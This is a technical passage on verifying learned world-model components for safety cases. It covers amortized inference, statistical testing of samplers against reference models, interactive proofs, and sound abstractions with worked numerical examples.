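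A programming language can enforce this condition. In probabilistic programming, a guide is a program that proposes values for a model's unknowns. *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) gives the example of a model that draws a positive number v and, if v is at least 2, a second number between 0 and 1. One faulty guide proposes only whole numbers for v, so it can never produce v = 2.5, and it omits the second number when v exceeds 10.

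In Wang and colleagues' language, the model and the guide run side by side and exchange messages. The guide sends each proposed value, and the model sends back which branch it has taken. A guide type describes the permitted sequence of messages, and the compiler works out the types in a few milliseconds. Wang and colleagues prove that a model and guide that fit the same type can produce the same records of random draws, which guarantees absolute continuity. Absolute continuity justifies importance sampling and MCMC, but variational training has further requirements, such as differentiability.

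A guide type certifies only which outcomes are possible. A guide that proposes the person on the left with probability 10⁻¹² would still be certified, but it would take about a trillion draws to propose that person once.

### Two designs for hierarchical models

Large models with repeated structure are a good test of how well amortized inference scales. In a hierarchical model, each group has its own parameters, which are drawn from a shared population distribution. For example, each driver has a typical reaction time, and these times have a mean and a spread across the population. A network that inferred all the parameters at once would need thousands of simulated drivers for every training example.

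Arruda, Sherry and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Amortized Inference for Large-Scale Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, avoid this by training on one group at a time. If η stands for the population parameters and Y₁ to Y_J for the data from J groups, then

p(η | Y₁, …, Y_J) ∝ p(η)^(1−J) · Π_j p(η | Y_j).

Each single-group posterior contains the prior once, so the first factor removes the extra copies. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a diffusion model can sample the population parameters from the sum of the single-group scores. A second network then infers each group's own parameters.

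The method scales well. Arruda and colleagues applied it to microscope images with over 250,000 pixels, treating each pixel as a group in a model with more than 750,000 parameters. The training simulations amounted to only about 350 full images. On a synthetic grid of 16,384 time series, the method took a few minutes on one GPU, whereas an MCMC method took about nine hours on 64 CPU cores. But its error on the population parameters was 0.09, compared with 0.01 for MCMC, and its calibration got worse as the number of groups grew.

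Calibration suffers because the combined posterior narrows as groups are added, while a bias shared by all the groups stays the same size. Suppose each group's data alone would give a posterior with a standard deviation of 1, and the network shifts each of these posteriors by 0.01 in the same direction. With 100 groups, the combined posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the shift is a tenth of a standard deviation and hardly matters. With 250,000 groups, the standard deviation is 0.002, and the same shift is five standard deviations. The estimate is still close to the true value, but the 95 percent interval almost never contains that value.

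Stevenson and colleagues' semi-amortized method alternates between two steps. A network draws each group's parameters given the current population parameters, and a conventional MCMC step then updates the population parameters given the group parameters. The same network is used for every group and can be reused in a different hierarchy without retraining. However, each new dataset needs its own chain, which must be checked for convergence.

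They compared three methods on a model of decision-making whose density nobody can compute, using 100 simulated datasets of 500 participants and nearly equal training budgets. These are averages over six population means and six population variances, with errors in units of the prior standard deviation:

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals, means | Coverage, variances | Error, means | Error, variances |
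|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-amortized | 93% | 89% | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Compositional | 75% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Direct network | 97% | 96% | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The direct network has the best coverage and the largest errors, because its posteriors stay close to the prior. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, since it received all 60,000 decisions in a dataset without being told which participant made each one, which makes the variation between participants very hard to estimate. The advantage over the compositional method is more convincing, although it comes from a single model.

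The semi-amortized posteriors are not exact either. On a model of school mathematics scores, Stevenson and colleagues trained a classifier to tell their draws from those of an exact sampler. Its accuracy was 50.8 percent for the population parameters, about chance, but 76.4 percent for all 21,757 parameters together. The exact sampler was also ten times faster on this model. On a model of bicycle hire at 200 stations, the classifier separated the full sets of parameters perfectly, though the population means were within 0.26 standard deviations of the reference. This error might be acceptable in a world model that uses only the population parameters, but might not be in one used to answer queries about particular combinations of stations.

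The method applies no Metropolis correction because the forward model may have no density, so errors can build up along the chain. Let D be the sum of the networks' KL errors, averaged over the exact posterior. Stevenson and colleagues prove that a chain started from the exact posterior is within total variation distance √(tD/2) of it after t rounds. The school example used 30,000 rounds, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.00007.

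They also prove that a small D doesn't guarantee that the chain's long-run distribution is accurate. In one case of their counterexample, B is a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability 0.02. The network that updates a second variable, A, is exact when B is "no" and wrong when B is "yes". D is only 0.077 nats because "yes" is rare. But the wrong updates almost always set A to a value that keeps B at "yes", so once the chain reaches "yes" it rarely leaves, and in the long run it spends 98 percent of its time there. The exact sampler for this example converges quickly, so slow mixing doesn't explain the error.

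### Posteriors over theories

The causes in a Bayesian inverse can also be whole theories of how the world works, as in the theory-sampling networks that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. For instance, a generative flow network can build a causal model one arrow at a time. It is trained to produce each theory h with probability proportional to p(h) · p(data | h), the prior times the likelihood.

Such a network is appealing because it wouldn't be limited to one theory. In the earlier epidemic example, the posterior would include both diseases that fit the early case counts, so the system wouldn't have to pick one arbitrarily. A cautious system could then refuse any action that would be harmful under at least one reasonably probable theory.

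The network is mathematically guaranteed to sample from the exact posterior if its training loss is zero for every possible theory. Nobody can check this condition by enumeration, because there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs on ten variables and training covers only a tiny fraction of them. If the network learns mainly from theories it generates itself, a theory it never generates adds nothing to the loss. Deliberate exploration makes such gaps less likely, but a low training loss doesn't rule them out.

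A missing theory can matter even if it is improbable. Suppose the network leaves out a theory that has a posterior probability of 1 percent and predicts a collision with probability 0.5. The calculated risk is then too low by about 0.005, while the specification allows a risk of only one in a million. To meet that specification, the network would have to find even theories with posterior probabilities of around one in a million if they predict a collision.

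Defenders of the approach can reply that more computation should reduce the error, and that anyone can test a suggested theory. If the theory's prior and likelihood are computable, an auditor can compare it with the theories the network has found and add it if the network missed it. This is an advantage over a black-box simulator. But the auditor can't test theories nobody has thought of, and convergence results that hold only in the limit don't establish how much computation is enough.

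Convergence also won't help if the modelling language can't express the true theory. As data accumulate, the posterior then typically concentrates on whichever available theory fits best, and the network assigns that theory increasing probability.

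## Testing a learned component against a reference model

If nobody knows how large a component's error is, and no bound from its training error applies, engineers can run the component many times and compare its outputs with those of a reference model. Let P be the component's output distribution for one fixed input, and Q the reference model's. A tolerant test has two thresholds, e₁ < e₂. With probability at least 2/3, it must

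- accept if the total variation distance between P and Q is less than e₁, and
- reject if the distance is more than e₂.

Repeating the test and taking the majority verdict makes errors less likely. If the distance falls between the thresholds, either verdict counts as correct, because no fixed number of samples can reliably distinguish a distance just below a single threshold from one just above it.

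Much of the classical theory sets e₁ to zero, so the test has to accept a component only if it matches the reference exactly. Suppose the reference is a fair coin and the component lands heads with probability 0.502. A standard test based on a million tosses rejects this component 98 percent of the time, although the difference would affect few applications. Since a learned component is almost never exactly right, the result of such a test depends mainly on the number of samples. Kumar, Meel and Pote (2023) make the same criticism of earlier work in *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning*. They also note that tolerant testing is about as hard as estimating the distance.

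### What samples alone can establish

Testing is easy when there are few possible outputs. If a detector reports either "person" or "clear" at random, about 18,000 reports on the same scene are enough to estimate its probabilities to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. But a pedestrian simulator that returns ten numbers of ten bits each has 2¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, and no test could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

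Even if the reference is simply the uniform distribution over N outcomes, a test of exact equality needs on the order of √N samples, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 bits. To see why, suppose a faulty component is uniform over only half of the outcomes, and nobody knows which half. Its distance from the reference is 0.5. A single output is no evidence of the fault, because any outcome could belong to the half that the component uses. The only clue is how often outputs repeat. Two outputs coincide with probability 1/N if the component is correct and 2/N if it is faulty. With a million outcomes, the expected numbers of coinciding pairs are:

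| Samples | Correct component | Faulty component |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 12.5 | 25 |

With far fewer than √N samples, both components will almost certainly produce a list without repeats, and the two lists look alike.

Two outputs coincide with probability Σ p(x)², which is at least (1 + 4ε²)/N for any distribution at distance ε from uniform. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) gives √N/ε² as the best possible rate for the number of samples needed to test equality with a known reference. If the reference can also only be sampled, the number rises to at least N^(2/3), about 10²⁰ for 100-bit outputs.

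Counting repeats doesn't work as a tolerant test. Suppose a component is uniform over a million outcomes except that, 1 percent of the time, it returns one particular outcome. Its distance from uniform is only 0.01, but two of its outputs coincide with probability 101 in a million, about fifty times as often as those of a component that misses half of the outcomes. A tolerant test would have to accept the first component and reject the second. According to *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026), tolerant uniformity testing over N outcomes needs on the order of N/log N samples, which is roughly 10²⁸ for 100-bit outputs.

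Testing is easier than in the worst case when the reference puts most of its probability on a few outcomes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a way to test a language model against a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine that can assign each string a probability. There are infinitely many strings, so the method truncates the problem to a finite one and then applies a standard test. In the worst case, the amount of testing required still grows with the square root of the number of remaining strings.

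### Asking the component to choose between two outputs

A test can avoid the square-root cost if it can do more than draw samples. Barbarik2, which Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, designed, needs two further kinds of access. It must be able to calculate how much more probable one output is than another under the reference. It must also be able to make the component choose between two given outputs, in proportion to the probabilities that the component normally gives them. Each round goes as follows:

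1. Draw an output x from the component and an output y from the reference. If they are the same, go to the next round.
2. Calculate how often a correct component would choose x over y, which is Q(x)/(Q(x) + Q(y)).
3. Make the component choose between x and y several thousand times.
4. Reject if it chooses x much more often than it should.

The test accepts if no round ends in rejection. In each round, x tends to be an output that the component produces too often, and y one that it produces too rarely. For the component that misses half of the outcomes, x always comes from the half it uses, and y comes from the other half with probability 1/2. When that happens, the component chooses x every time, whereas a correct one would choose it half of the time. The experiments used 14 rounds and rejected a component if it chose x more than 58 percent of the time in any round. With these settings, the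 test would miss this fault about once in 16,000 tests, however large N is.

Meel and colleagues tested samplers, which are programs that take a logical formula and return a random solution. To make a sampler choose between two solutions x and y, Barbarik2 adds a condition that only x and y satisfy, along with extra variables that keep the new formula similar to the original. This works only if the sampler gives x and y the same relative probabilities on the new formula as on the original. Meel and colleagues call this assumption subquery consistency and say nobody knows how to test it. Barbarik2 guarantees that good samplers pass and bad ones fail, but only the second guarantee depends on the assumption. A sampler that handled the new formulas correctly and the original badly would pass, and passing a bad sampler is the mistake that matters most for a safety case.

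They ran the test on 72 benchmark problems with three samplers, one of which has a mathematical guarantee of accuracy:

| Sampler | Guarantee | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wUniGen | Yes | 35 | 0 | 37 |
| wSTS | No | 7 | 62 | 3 |
| wQuicksampler | No | 4 | 68 | 0 |

The test gave no verdict for wUniGen on 37 problems because wUniGen couldn't handle them. The many rejections are some evidence that subquery consistency holds in practice. But nobody knows the true distances in the 11 cases where the test accepted a sampler without a guarantee, so those verdicts could be wrong.

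In the worst case, the number of samples Barbarik2 needs grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest reference probabilities, which reached 10¹¹ in the benchmarks. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2022) introduces a successor, Barbarik3, that removes this dependence. Barbarik3 sorts outputs into buckets whose reference probabilities differ by at most a factor of two, checks how often the component's outputs fall in each bucket, and then compares pairs only within a bucket. The number of samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits. With a limit of 10⁸ samples and 16 hours per problem, Barbarik3 returned a result on all 87 practical problems, while Barbarik2 did so on 16. On the examples listed in the paper, which have between 7 and 55 bits, Barbarik3 used between 30,000 and 125,000 samples.

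The thresholds in these experiments were far apart. Barbarik3 had to reject a sampler only if its distance was more than 0.9, and had to accept one only if it gave every outcome a probability within 5 percent of the correct one. On one seven-bit problem, Barbarik2 accepted a sampler after 24 million samples and Barbarik3 rejected it after 30,000. Both verdicts could be correct by the tests' definitions, because the sampler may fall between the thresholds, where either verdict is allowed.

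A world model would need much stricter thresholds. Lowering the rejection threshold from 0.9 to 0.01 multiplies one term of Barbarik3's query complexity by about 66 million (90⁴). The test would then guarantee acceptance only if every probability were within 0.09 percent of its reference value. A learned component that never produced some very rare output would fall outside this guarantee, even if its total variation distance from the reference were tiny.

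### Fixing the first part of an output

Kumar and colleagues designed a test that is tolerant in total variation distance and works even if the reference is only a sampler. The tester must be able to fix some bits of an output and ask for a random completion, which is called subcube conditioning. Their algorithm only ever fixes the first few bits:

1. Draw an output x from the reference.
2. Estimate P(x) and Q(x) one bit at a time. At each position, fix the earlier bits to match x and draw completions until the next bit has matched x a set number of times. That number divided by the number of draws estimates the bit's conditional probability, and multiplying the estimates for all the bits gives the probability of x.
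3. Calculate max(0, 1 − P(x)/Q(x)), and average this over many draws of x.

The average estimates the total variation distance. If the component almost never produces a certain bit value, the estimate would need a huge number of draws, so the algorithm first mixes a little coin-flip noise into each of the component's bits. This changes the distance by only a small, known amount.

The number of draws grows as n³/(e₂ − e₁)⁵ for n bits. For 100 bits and a gap of 0.1, this is 10¹¹ before constant and logarithmic factors. With those factors, the limit that Kumar and colleagues set in the algorithm is about 10²¹ draws. Constants in proofs are often far larger than necessary, but Kumar and colleagues report no experiments showing how many draws the algorithm needs in practice. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (2025) improves the rate to n²/ε⁴ for estimating the distance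 to within ε, or 10⁸ in the same example before constants. Kumar and colleagues also cite a lower bound of about n/log n.

Whether this helps with a neural network depends on the network's family. An autoregressive network can continue from any prefix, so it can supply the required completions. It usually also returns the probability of each possible next element, so step 2 only requires multiplication. If the reference also has an explicit density, about 18,000 samples are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, regardless of the number of bits. The probabilities must include the effects of the temperature and top-p settings. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) studies how to estimate this distance given different kinds of access to such networks. A provider that hides the probabilities but lets users supply the opening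 words still allows prefix conditioning.

Normalizing flows have exact densities, so the average in step 3 also works for them, even with continuous outputs. A learned simulator can start from any state, so a tester can fix the first steps of a rollout and sample the rest, provided the state includes all of the simulator's memory. GANs and most diffusion models are harder to test. The usual methods for filling in missing parts of an image with a diffusion model only approximate the model's own conditional distribution, so the test would be checking a different stochastic map.

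The costs for N = 2ⁿ outcomes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors of 1/ε, are as follows:

| Access | Question | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Samples, known reference | Equal, or farther than ε? | √N/ε² |
| Samples, uniform reference | Closer than e₁, or farther than e₂? | N/log N for fixed thresholds |
| Choice within any set of outputs, known reference | Equal, or farther than ε? | 1/ε² |
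| Completions of a prefix | What is the distance, to within ε? | n²/ε⁴ |
| Explicit densities for both | What is the distance, to within ε? | 1/ε² |

The third row lists the most powerful form of conditional sampling. *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025) credits two groups with showing that the number of queries a test needs with this form doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. But Kumar and colleagues know of no practical way to provide this kind of sampling for arbitrary sets.

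### Continuous outputs

With continuous outputs, exact repeats are too rare to count. Engineers instead usually compare a sample from the component with a sample from the reference. A kernel two-sample test uses a similarity function k that equals 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

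where x and x′ are independent outputs of the component, and y and y′ of the reference. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. To judge whether an estimate is too large, the tester pools the two samples, divides them at random into two new groups, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this many times. The test rejects if the original value is larger than, say, 95 percent of the recalculated ones.

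A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell the component's outputs from the reference's and measures its accuracy on new outputs. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance, so an accuracy of a implies a distance of at least 2a − 1. For example, a classifier recognised semi-amortized posterior draws for the school mathematics model with 76.4 percent accuracy, which indicates a distance of at least about 0.53.

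Both tests tend to lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the reference's coordinates are independent standard normal variables and the component shifts one of them by 1. The total variation distance is 0.38 however many coordinates there are. But with a Gaussian kernel as wide as the typical distance between outputs, the MMD is 0.41 in one dimension and 0.055 in a hundred, because the other 99 coordinates account for nearly all of the distance between two outputs. A classifier can do better if it learns which coordinate is shifted, but learning this takes more data as the number of coordinates grows.

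A test's failure to reject doesn't bound the distance between the component and the reference. For example, if a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, a standard test of fairness with 20 tosses fails to reject 87 percent of the time. More samples help with coins, but for continuous outputs no number of samples can give an upper bound on the total variation distance without further assumptions. Suppose a generator has memorised a million reference outputs and returns one of them at random. Its distance from a continuous reference is 1, but 300 outputs have a 96 percent chance of containing no repeat. If it had memorised 10³⁰ outputs, no practical test would be likely to find a repeat. Assuming that both densities are smooth rules out such generators, but the number of samples needed to bound the distance then typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

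One can bound the MMD itself from above, because its estimation error shrinks at the same rate in any dimension. But the MMD can be small even when the total variation distance is large, as the shifted coordinate shows.

### A distribution for every input

So far the input has been fixed, but a stochastic map has a separate distribution for each input. The approach that needs the least computation is to draw inputs at random, run the component and the reference once on each, and compare the two sets of input-output pairs. The distance between the two joint distributions equals the average of the distances for individual inputs, so this tests only the average. A simulator that is always wrong on wet cobblestones could pass if they are rare in the test data.

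An engineer can learn more by testing inputs one at a time. If 299 randomly chosen inputs all pass, and every individual test result is correct, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the distance exceeds e₂ on at most 1 percent of inputs. At 100,000 samples per input, this takes about 30 million samples. The average distance is then at most e₂ + 0.01, and the engineer can use this bound in the coupling argument if the inputs came from runs of the reference system. The error can be any size on the remaining 1 percent of inputs, and the 299 tested inputs would probably include none of the rarest situations.

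This approach also needs a reference that engineers can run many times on the same input. A recording of real traffic has only one outcome for each scene, and the same scene never occurs again. Engineers who use recordings as the reference can test only the average, unless they assume that similar scenes have similar distributions.

### Help from an untrusted prover

The seller of a component may know far more about the component's output distribution than a buyer could learn from samples. In an interactive proof, a prover with this knowledge exchanges messages with a verifier who has only a few samples. The proof must let an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and give any prover, however powerful, only a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Chiesa and Gur introduced such proofs for claims about distributions in 2018.

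A prover can greatly reduce the number of samples the verifier needs. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026), estimating a distribution's entropy, its number of possible outputs or its distance from uniform takes roughly N samples without a prover, where N is the size of the domain. Herman and Rothblum reduced this to roughly √N with a prover, which is still about 10¹⁵ samples for 100-bit outputs.

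If the claim is that a distribution is uniform, every protocol needs at least on the order of √N samples. Canonne and colleagues repeat Chiesa and Gur's explanation that when the claim is true, an honest prover's messages depend only on the uniform distribution, which the verifier already knows. The verifier could therefore generate those messages itself, and the protocol would become an ordinary uniformity test, which is subject to the same √N lower bound. The bound also holds with more than one prover.

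Proving that a distribution is far from a reference can be much cheaper. Canonne and colleagues use a guessing game:

1. The verifier tosses a fair coin, draws an output from either the component or the reference accordingly, and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover guesses where the output came from.
3. The verifier checks the guess.

The prover's best strategy is to name whichever distribution gives the output the higher probability. This guess is right with probability (1 + d)/2, which is 75 percent for a component that misses half of the outcomes. If the two distributions are identical, no strategy is right more than half of the time. To distinguish a distance of 0.5 from one of 0.1, the verifier can play about 150 rounds and accept if more than 65 percent of the guesses are right. The number of rounds doesn't depend on N.

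Reversing the game wouldn't prove that the distributions are close, because a dishonest prover could guess wrong on purpose. A safety case usually needs a proof of closeness, so the protocol that needs few samples is more useful to a critic than to the manufacturer. An auditor who has found that a simulator differs from its reference could prove this to a buyer with a few hundred samples. For a uniform reference, Canonne and colleagues also give a version that reveals almost nothing else about the distribution to a verifier who follows the protocol.

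Closeness testing may become practical if the verifier has both a prover and stronger access, such as conditional samples. Du and colleagues cite recent work in which the number of conditional samples such a verifier needs is only polylogarithmic in N, so it grows like a power of the number of bits.

### Verifying an average score

Some safety arguments depend on a single number, such as a detector's miss rate over some distribution of scenes. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how a model's owner could prove such a claim to an auditor. Let g be the gap between the largest error in the claimed rate that the auditor would accept and the smallest that the auditor must detect. Without the owner's help, the auditor has to draw and label about 1/g² scenes. In a simple protocol, the auditor draws the scenes, the owner labels all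 of them, and the auditor relabels a random sample. To move the measured rate by 0.01, the owner would have to mislabel at least 1 percent of the scenes, and 300 random checks would catch at least one false label with probability 95 percent. For g = 0.01, the auditor therefore labels about 300 scenes instead of about 10,000.

The auditor still has to draw about 1/g² scenes. Couteau and colleagues prove that in general no protocol can avoid this if the scenes come from the real world. If a program generates the scenes and both parties can choose its random seed, about 1/g scenes are enough. But the result then applies to the synthetic scenes, and Couteau and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely want to know how a model performs on those.

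The two parties may also label the same scene differently, for instance if a child is mostly hidden behind a car. If they disagree on 2 percent of scenes, the protocol that Couteau and colleagues designed for such cases works only if g is more than 0.04, twice the disagreement rate. A better detector may have a miss rate well below 0.04, so disagreement between labellers could be a more serious obstacle than the number of samples.

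An auditor needs even fewer checks if there are two competing provers and at least one is honest. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a buyer choosing between two models when finding the correct answer for any input requires an expensive experiment. Both provers report what they claim are the correct answers for a sample of inputs. If their reports differ, the buyer runs one experiment on a disputed input, discards the reports of the prover who was wrong, and trusts the other's.

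This lets the buyer use a single experiment to choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any ε > 0. To keep this guarantee when both error rates are tiny, the buyer has to sample inputs on which the two models disagree, and these may be extremely rare. Canetti and colleagues give a protocol in which the provers supply such inputs and the buyer can check that the sampling was fair. In general, however, the provers' work grows exponentially with the size of the input, and the buyer learns only which model is better, not whether either is good enough.

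## Agreement with a partial formal model

The tests in the last section require a reference model that covers the component's whole output for every input under test, and few reference models do. For example, a textbook model of braking predicts stopping distance from speed and friction, but it omits steering, brake temperature and pedestrians, and it is reliable only on some kinds of road. A learned simulator may cover all of these, so an engineer comparing the two has to decide what counts as agreement.

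### Equality after discarding variables

The strictest option is to discard the variables that the reference lacks and require the two distributions over the remaining variables to be equal. If the simulator returns a stopping distance and a brake temperature, but the reference covers only stopping distance, the engineer ignores the temperature and compares the distributions of stopping distance. If they are equal, a verifier can conclude that any claim about stopping distance has the same probability in the simulator as in the reference. It can conclude nothing about temperature or how temperature relates to stopping distance.

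Rollouts are harder, because the reference usually lacks some of the simulator's inputs too. Suppose the simulator distinguishes dry, damp and wet roads, while the reference has only "dry" and "not dry". Let φ be the function that forgets the extra detail, f one step of the simulator and g one step of the reference. The requirement is

φ ∘ f = g ∘ φ.

The condition is that simulating a step and then discarding the detail gives the same distribution as discarding the detail first and then running the reference. If this holds for one step from every detailed state, it holds for any number of steps. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning researchers already use this condition under the name "model-irrelevance abstraction". Such an abstraction merges two states only if they have the same outputs and the same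 probabilities of moving to each merged state.

Learned simulators will rarely agree exactly with a partial formal model. For example, if the car stops in time with probability 0.90 on damp roads and 0.60 on wet ones, no single probability for "not dry" is right for both.

### Agreement on a stated domain

Other references have all the right variables but hold only under some conditions, such as dry roads and speeds below 80 km/h. The simulator agrees with such a reference on a domain D if both give the same distribution for every input in D. By the coupling argument, the two systems can then be run together so that they stay identical until they leave D, and the probability of any event differs between them by at most the probability of leaving. That probability is the same in both systems because they match until they leave, so the engineer can calculate it from the reference. If the reference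 gives a 0.001 chance of a collision and a 0.002 chance of leaving D, the simulator's chance of a collision is at most 0.003.

A full world model would need many such references. A plan quoted in a comment on the Alignment Forum post *A list of core AI safety problems* calls for a formal language that can hold several scientific explanations with "overlapping domains of validity". The commenter suspects that this is the hard part. Where domains overlap, though, the explanations can be checked against each other. Suppose one tyre model is meant for speeds below 80 km/h and another for speeds above 60 km/h. If they give incompatible stopping distances at 70 km/h, at least one of them is wrong or has too wide a domain.

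### Sound abstraction

A sound abstraction gives up equality. For each abstract state it permits a range of behaviours, and everything the detailed model can do has to fall within that range. Dalrymple and colleagues want their Level 4 models to stand in this relation to the laws of physics. *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis* (2026) writes the condition for programs as an inequality, which for a single map becomes

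f ⪯ γ(f♯).

Here f is the detailed model, f♯ is the abstraction, γ translates the abstraction into the set of detailed behaviours it permits, and ⪯ means "lies within". For the three kinds of road, a sound abstraction could look like this:

| Detailed road | Chance of stopping in time | Abstract road | Permitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.98 | Dry | 0.95 to 1 |
| Damp | 0.90 | Not dry | 0.50 to 0.95 |
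| Wet | 0.60 | Not dry | 0.50 to 0.95 |

A verifier can use the abstraction to prove that the car's probability of failing to stop is at most 0.5 when the road isn't dry. This bound also holds for damp and wet roads in the detailed model. However, a violation that the abstraction permits may not occur in the detailed model. If the specification allows a failure probability of up to 0.45, the abstraction permits a violation, although the probability in the detailed model never exceeds 0.40. Separate entries for damp and wet roads would remove this false alarm. *Probabilistic Program Abstractions* (2017) describes a trade-off in which adding distinctions makes an abstraction more precise but harder to build and analyse.

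Composing abstractions increases false alarms. *Abstract Compilation as Abstraction of Operator Semantics, applied to Cost Analysis* (2026) notes that composing two best possible abstractions gives a sound result that is generally not the best possible. For example, suppose a controller splits a braking force of 10 kilonewtons between the front and rear axles, with 4 to 6 on each. If an abstraction records only the range for each axle, a second component that adds the forces gets a total between 8 and 12, although the true total is always 10.

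The inequality is easy to apply in the wrong direction when a component is learned. Suppose the formal model permits a pedestrian any path at under three metres per second, and a learned simulator always predicts that pedestrians stand still. The formal model is a sound abstraction of the simulator because it permits everything the simulator predicts. A proof from the formal model therefore covers the simulator, as well as real pedestrians if they stay below that speed. But a proof from the simulator covers neither the other permitted paths nor real pedestrians. An engineer with both models should use the formal one for the safety proof and the simulator for questions about what usually happens.

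For some parts of the world, nobody knows how to write an abstraction that is both sound and useful. A commenter on the LessWrong post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce one for human psychology. What a person might be persuaded to do has no limit comparable to the physical limit on walking speed. An abstraction that permits every reaction is sound, but almost nothing useful follows from it.

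### Testing a generator of theories by its credence

Another way to use partial references is the Level 2 strategy on Dalrymple and colleagues' list, which checks how much credence a learned generator of causal models assigns to human-made causal models.

The human-made model may have three variables while the generated models have three hundred, so the human-made model's credence has to be the total probability of all the generated models that agree with it, in one of the senses above. If agreement means equality, this total will often be zero, because a continuous distribution assigns probability zero to a friction coefficient of exactly 0.7. If agreement means falling within what the human-made model permits, vague models pass too easily, and one that permits every stopping distance gets a credence of 1. The tester has to choose a tolerance and should require a higher credence for vaguer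 models.

How much credence the generator must give a human model depends on what the generator is for. A small credence is enough for a system that keeps learning from plentiful data. Suppose the generator gives credence w to a human model h. Its averaged prediction then assigns any data at least w times the probability that h assigns, so its total log loss is at most ln(1/w) worse than h's, however much data arrives. With w = 0.001, this is 6.9 nats. The fair coin from the first section gained 0.0204 nats per toss on its rival, so about 340 tosses would make up the deficit.

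When a system must avoid a collision before it has any data, the threshold depends instead on the permitted risk, as it did for the theories that a generative flow network might miss.

A fixed threshold can also fail a good generator, because some human models are false and should get less credence as evidence accumulates. Comparing two human models avoids this problem. If both have explicit densities, the ratio of their credences should equal the ratio of their priors times the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data. In the epidemic example, early case counts fit a ten-day and a two-day infectious period equally well, so those counts should leave the ratio unchanged. The tester still has to choose the prior ratio.

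Credence can also depend on how someone writes a model down. A language model assigns probabilities to texts, and a model with five equations can be written in 120 orders. If all the orders are equally likely, each text gets 1/120 of the model's credence. The tester should add up the probabilities of all the texts with the same meaning, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs have the same meaning.

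The choice of variables matters even when every text is unique. Suppose the friction coefficient lies between 0.1 and 1, and anything below 0.2 counts as icy. A generator that treats all coefficients as equally likely gives icy roads a credence of 11 percent. Stopping distance at a given speed is inversely proportional to the coefficient, and a generator that treats all distances as equally likely gives icy roads a credence of 56 percent. Both choices look neutral. Enough data about the road would eventually make the difference unimportant, but the test is supposed to give assurance about roads with little data.

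A pass is very weak evidence about how the generator handles situations that no human model covers. If the tested models together receive 30 percent of the credence, the other 70 percent could go to anything. The generator may also have memorised the tested models from scientific papers in its training data. To avoid this, testers could use models developed after the training data ended. If 59 such models, chosen at random, all passed, the testers could be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of models from the same source would pass. This would be evidence that the generator can find the kind of theories people find, but it wouldn't show that the generator gives any credence to the right theory of a phenomenon that nobody has explained.

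### Learned abstractions with a measured error

A system could also learn a small formal model, together with an estimate of its error, instead of relying on models that people already have. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes building agents this way. In a simple version, an encoder network assigns each observation to one of finitely many abstract states, and the agent learns the transition probabilities between them. A model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in such a model, then finds the chance of violating the specification. The abstraction error is the average difference between φ ∘ f and g ∘ φ, where φ is now the encoder, f the real environment and g the abstract model.

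Suppose the error averages 0.0001 per step in total variation distance, over the states that the agent visits in the real environment. Over 100 steps, it adds at most 0.01 to the probability of any event. If the model checker finds a collision probability of 0.002, the true probability is at most 0.012. Estimating the error doesn't require equations for the environment, but the agent has to be able to act in it or in a faithful simulator.

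Delgrange acknowledges that current error estimates are conservative and often static. They rely on the assumption that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state, and both assumptions fail once the agent changes its behaviour. His example is a delivery robot that trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that never appeared in the data drive through it. He wants the agent to update local error estimates as it operates, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. His vision paper reports no experiments with the complete system. The error estimates would also have to be high in places the agent has hardly visited, and the overconfident ensembles described earlier suggest that this is difficult.

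Engineers of physical systems have an older method that bounds the error before anyone uses the prediction. A reduced-order model replaces a detailed simulation, which might take hours, with a few variables that capture most of the behaviour. For a stable linear system, balanced truncation gives each internal variable a number σ that measures how strongly it connects inputs to outputs, then drops the variables with the smallest σ. For every input signal, including untested ones, the output error is at most 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …) times the size of the input, where the sum covers the dropped variables. If their σ values are 0.01, 0.004 and 0.001, the error is at most 3 percent of the input's size.

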